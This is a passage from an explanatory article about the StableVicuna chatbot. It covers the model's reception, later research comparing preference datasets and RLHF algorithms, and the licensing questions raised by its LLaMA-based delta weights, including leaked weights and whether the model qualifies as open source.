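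The Decoder was more critical, warning that training chatbots on other chatbots' output could reinforce existing errors and biases with each round of training. It also warned that hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) could get worse if the training answers contain information that the original model never learned. These were reasonable concerns about StableVicuna, since OpenAI's models had written most of its SFT data. The drop in factuality in FLASK fits the warning about hallucinations but doesn't confirm it, because Vicuna had also learned from a chatbot's answers.

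The warmest assessment came from Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, in two Stanford talks in 2024. On a slide in *Life after DPO*, he described StableVicuna's method as standard and added "Ahead of its time!" In *Aligning Open Language Models*, he said that CarperAI "got PPO to work" when few open groups knew how to do RLHF. He also recalled "solid" human evaluations, although Stability AI's announcement doesn't describe any.

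In the *RLHF roundup* in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert suggests that StableVicuna was perhaps the last decent PPO-trained model near the state of the art until his own group's models in mid-2024. Meta released Llama 2 Chat, which was also trained with PPO, in July 2023, so he was presumably thinking of smaller groups. His praise is mainly about the method and its timing, so it is compatible with test results that show little or no gain over Vicuna.

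### The promised newer version

Stability AI said it would improve StableVicuna "over the coming weeks". When QuantumBolt suggested retraining it on Vicuna v1.1, the reply was that a new version was "on the horizon" and that CarperAI was already testing it internally.

CarperAI doesn't appear to have released the new version. In June 2026, its Hugging Face page still listed a single StableVicuna model, last updated on 19 May 2023, three weeks after the announcement, and the public demo was paused. Lambert's explanation, which he presented as an impression, was that priorities at Stability AI had shifted. Neither organization appears to have explained publicly what happened.

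### What later research found about the data

Researchers have since tested the kinds of preference data that CarperAI used. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang, Lambert and colleagues used DPO to train one 13-billion-parameter SFT model separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They averaged the results of 11 benchmarks across six categories. The SFT model scored 56.8 before preference training.

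Two of the datasets are close to what CarperAI used. HH-RLHF raised the average to 58.1. SHP-2, a larger successor to the Reddit-based SHP, raised it only to 56.9 despite having 500,000 comparisons. SHP-2 improved truthfulness by 5.6 points but lowered coding by 4.8. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, reached 61.0 with about 61,000 comparisons. A language model rated its answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

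These results suggest that StableVicuna's preference data was a serious limitation. Most of the comparisons probably came from Reddit votes, the source most similar to the data that barely helped in these experiments. CarperAI could not have used UltraFeedback, which appeared months after StableVicuna. Ivison and colleagues also found that preference training on any of the datasets hardly changed factual knowledge, which is consistent with StableVicuna's flat MMLU score.

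UltraFeedback's success also complicates The Decoder's warning, because a model's judgments were better training data than most human judgments. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports the emphasis on quality over quantity. It keeps the DPO training procedure fixed and finds that a smaller, curated mixture of preference data does better than larger individual datasets.

### What later research found about PPO

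Ivison and colleagues also compared PPO with DPO on five datasets, with the same starting model and preference data for both. PPO was ahead by 0.7 points on average. It scored 62.2 to DPO's 61.0 with UltraFeedback, but only 57.9 to 57.8 with HH-RLHF. The choice of PPO therefore probably made little difference on data like CarperAI's, and better data would have helped much more. A larger reward model might not have helped much either, since going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the UltraFeedback result by only 0.6 points.

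PPO did worse than DPO in a benchmark from Google Research, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark compared sixteen to eighteen RLHF algorithms (the paper's counts differ) in more than 3,500 training runs, and one of its tasks used HH-RLHF. Depending on the task and the judge, answers from PPO-trained models beat those from the SFT model 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 62% to 69% for DPO and 64% to 69% for REINFORCE with a baseline, a simpler and older reinforcement learning method.

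The two studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Ivison and colleagues used ordinary DPO, while Spangher and colleagues used a version that collects new preferences during training, which removes one of PPO's main advantages. Spangher and colleagues also worked with 2-billion-parameter models, judged each algorithm on only 200 prompts, and estimated that their judge was right 70% of the time. They tried three values for each of three PPO settings, which may be too few for an algorithm so sensitive to its settings. Their results are good evidence that PPO is hard to get right on a limited budget, but weaker evidence about how well it can perform. CarperAI probably had a limited budget too and may have faced the same difficulty.

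PPO remains in use, though it is no longer the default it was in early 2023. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents PPO, DPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as representative methods. GRPO won 63% to 75% of the time in the Google benchmark. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but generally does without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1.

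## Licences and how open the model was

CarperAI built StableVicuna from other people's models and data, and most of these came with conditions. Meta's were the strictest.

### Meta's licence for LLaMA

According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company gave access case by case to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* lets licensees reproduce, distribute and modify the software "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". They can't pass this permission on without Meta's written consent, and they lose it automatically if they break the terms. The restrictions also cover derivative works and data that LLaMA generates. Some apply even to non-commercial use, including bans on military use, surveillance and biometric processing.

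Stability AI wrote that because of this licence "we can only release the weights of our model as deltas". Lambert also recalled that the licence prohibited uploads to Hugging Face. The licence's wording is less clear. It allows distribution for non-commercial research, and its definition of "software" covers programs, algorithms and code without mentioning model weights. Publishing deltas was still the cautious choice, because a public upload would have reached people whom Meta never approved, and CarperAI could not give them permission to use LLaMA.

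Another reason for caution was a takedown notice that an agent for Meta sent to GitHub on 20 March 2023, less than six weeks before StableVicuna's release. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and demanded the removal of a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and its copies, 403 repositories in total.

### How delta weights work

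Suppose that one of LLaMA's 13 billion weights is 0.50, and that training by Vicuna's developers and then CarperAI changed it to 0.53. CarperAI published only the difference:

$$0.53 - 0.50 = 0.03$$

A user who has LLaMA adds the delta to the original weight and gets StableVicuna's:

$$0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53$$

CarperAI's script does this for every weight. Someone without LLaMA has only the 0.03 and can't tell whether the weight went from 0.50 to 0.53 or from −1.20 to −1.17. CarperAI could therefore publish the results of its training without distributing LLaMA. The deltas also include Vicuna's changes, so users didn't need a separate copy of Vicuna.

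The deltas may have been subject to Meta's licence. CarperAI needed LLaMA's weights to calculate them, so Meta could have argued that they were a derivative work. CarperAI would then have had to rely on the licence's permission to distribute such works for non-commercial research.

### The licence on the deltas

CarperAI released the deltas under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people share and adapt the material if they give credit (BY), avoid commercial use (NC) and publish any adaptations under the same licence (SA). The merged model also contains LLaMA, so its users also have to follow Meta's terms, which allow only non-commercial research and so don't cover running a chatbot at home for fun.

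The download page is inconsistent about the licence. CarperAI gives CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 in two places, but the section on intended use links to CC BY-NC 4.0, which has no ShareAlike condition. That link is in the sentence that allows users to fine-tune the model further. CC BY-NC-SA requires people who publish their own fine-tuned version to use the same licence for it, while CC BY-NC would let them choose different terms for their own contribution.

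The link is probably a mistake, since Stability AI also gave the licence as CC BY-NC-SA. The last edit to the page in CarperAI's history is from 28 April 2023, so nobody seems to have corrected it.

### Conditions on the training data

OpenAI's models generated most of the SFT data. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes OpenAI's March 2023 terms, which barred customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". StableVicuna was a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT, so on a plain reading of the terms it competed, although a free research model can't have taken much business from OpenAI.

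CarperAI was in a better legal position than the people who generated the data. Henderson and Lemley argue that terms of use bind only those who deal directly with the AI company, so a third party who finds the output online has not agreed to them. OpenAI might have replied that CarperAI's staff had accepted the terms when they opened their own accounts. LMSYS told users of Vicuna's demo that OpenAI's terms applied, but CarperAI did not mention them on StableVicuna's download page.

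Alpaca's data had its own licence, which the Stanford Alpaca repository gives as CC BY-NC 4.0, and the repository limits Alpaca to research use. Stability AI had released its StableLM base models eight days before StableVicuna under a licence that allows commercial use, but it made the chat versions non-commercial, in line with Alpaca's licence. By the same reasoning, StableVicuna would have been non-commercial even if LLaMA had come with no restrictions.

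Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through the ShareGPT browser plug-in, with no obvious reason to expect that they would be used to train a chatbot. Lambert calls this a "legal gray area", because most such datasets have no licence and were created or released without consent. He contrasts the ShareGPT data with WildChat, a later project that gave people free use of a chatbot and asked for their consent at the start. CarperAI used the ShareGPT conversations only indirectly, through Vicuna. LMSYS had no plan to release its dataset, so outsiders couldn't check it for private information.

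The preference data came with fewer restrictions. Anthropic released HH-RLHF under the MIT licence and OpenAssistant released OASST1 under Apache 2.0, both of which allow commercial use. SHP is harder to classify because it reproduces posts and comments from Reddit. Any copyright in that text belongs mostly to the people who wrote it, so Stanford could not license it for them.

### What courts have tested

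A licence can include conditions that no court would enforce. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction over terms like these. Companies had only suspended some accounts.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a lawsuit would succeed. They think model weights are probably not copyrightable, partly because a court could see them as purely functional. An open licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, so if the weights aren't copyrightable, nobody would need permission to copy them, and both Meta's licence and CarperAI's would lose most of their force.

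Meta could instead have sued for breach of contract, since applicants had accepted its agreement. But some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. Someone who got LLaMA from a stranger may never have made a contract with Meta. Clauses that forbid building competing models, like the one in OpenAI's terms, could also conflict with antitrust law.

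These arguments concern untested law, and Henderson and Lemley themselves call the legal position uncertain. Meta took the opposite view of its copyright when it sent the takedown notice to GitHub. GitHub acted on Meta's claim without any court deciding whether the copyright existed.

### Leaked weights and merged copies

By the time StableVicuna came out, Meta had lost control over who had LLaMA. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported on 8 March that the model had leaked to the forum 4chan and that anyone could download it. Two US senators wrote in a letter that the full model had appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days of Meta's announcement (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

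The Hugging Face user TheBloke uploaded a complete copy of StableVicuna, with the weights already merged, on 28 April, the day of the announcement, according to the commit history of *stable-vicuna-13B-HF* (TheBloke, 2023). On StableVicuna's discussion page, joaomoreno asked in *How to combine weights?* why CarperAI didn't provide the full weights, and the reply included a link to TheBloke's copy. Another user had merged the deltas with LLaMA weights that a third party had posted on Hugging Face, and warned that this took about 70 GB of memory. People who used TheBloke's copy didn't have to merge the weights themselves or apply to Meta.

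The merged copies also exposed LLaMA 13B's original weights, because anyone can recover them, apart from rounding, by subtracting the public deltas from StableVicuna's full weights. For example, if a full weight is 0.53 and its delta is 0.03, the original LLaMA weight is 0.50.

The licence information became less reliable as copies spread. Featherless' *TheBloke/stable-vicuna-13B-HF* (2023), a hosting company's listing of the merged model, was still online in June 2026 and gives CarperAI's licence correctly. Featherless' *LLMs/Stable-Vicuna-13B* (2023), a listing of what appears to be another copy, gives the licence as GPL-3.0, a software licence that allows commercial use. Neither Meta nor CarperAI had permitted commercial use.

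The deltas served their purpose of keeping CarperAI from distributing LLaMA. They did little to limit who could use StableVicuna and mainly inconvenienced people who followed the official instructions.

### Was it open source?

The European Open Source AI Index last updated its StableVicuna entry in September 2025. Its assessors found a description of the fine-tuning data but no training code, paper, datasheet (a standard form for documenting a dataset) or API.

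Two details in the entry look wrong. The assessors write that LLaMA's pre-training data "has nowhere been disclosed or documented", but Meta's paper on LLaMA lists the sources and their proportions, though Meta didn't release the dataset itself. The assessors also call the licence the "Meta Community License", which resembles the name of Llama 2's licence, not the original LLaMA's. Correcting these details would not make StableVicuna look much more open.

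The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. StableVicuna does not meet it:

| OSI requirement | StableVicuna |
|---|---|
| Freedom to use the system for any purpose | No. The deltas are non-commercial, and LLaMA is limited to research |
| Model parameters under open terms | No. CarperAI published only deltas, under a non-commercial licence |
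| Complete code for training and running the model | No. trlX is public, but the code for this training run is not |
| Enough information about the data to build an equivalent system | Partly. CarperAI named its datasets but not their proportions, and Vicuna's conversations are unpublished |

StableVicuna's licence also failed to meet OSI's definition of open-source software, which dates from the 1990s and already excluded licences that forbid business use. That definition is a fairer test of a 2023 release than one published 18 months later.

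The label better describes how CarperAI worked. Anyone could download the deltas, its five datasets and the trlX library, and the main PPO settings were public. OpenAI had released nothing comparable for ChatGPT. A team with enough hardware could have attempted a similar training run on a different base model, which was arguably more useful to researchers than the right to use StableVicuna commercially.

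The Decoder also called StableVicuna "open-source" in its headline, but the article said that commercial use was not allowed. Stability AI's announcement referred to "open access and open source models", as if the two were different. "Open access" would have been more accurate for StableVicuna, since "open source" might have led businesses to assume that they could build products on it.

### Llama 2

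Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, less than three months after StableVicuna. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) covers "trained model weights" and lets developers distribute modified versions in full if they include a copy of the agreement. It also allows commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. It prohibits using Llama 2 or its output to improve other language models, a restriction similar to OpenAI's. Meta dropped that rule a year later with Llama 3.1.

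Developers who used Llama 2 no longer needed deltas. Lambert, who remembered them as "really frustrating" for users, was thankful for the change. But Llama 2's more permissive terms did not apply to the original LLaMA. Nine days after Llama 2 came out, Stability AI was still editing the page for *StableBeluga1-Delta* (2023), a later model built on the original LLaMA and also released as deltas under a non-commercial licence. Even for a model based on Llama 2, Stability AI's *Stability Beluga Research License* ruled out commercial and production use.

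Llama 2's new licence terms did not apply to StableVicuna. To benefit from them, CarperAI would have had to repeat the training on Llama 2, and the conditions on Alpaca's data and OpenAI's outputs would still have applied. The change caused some confusion. In *Stable Vicuna 13B*, a later set of compressed copies, TheBloke described the model as based on Llama 2 and claimed that Llama 2's licence applied alongside CarperAI's. In fact, StableVicuna was still subject to the original LLaMA licence.
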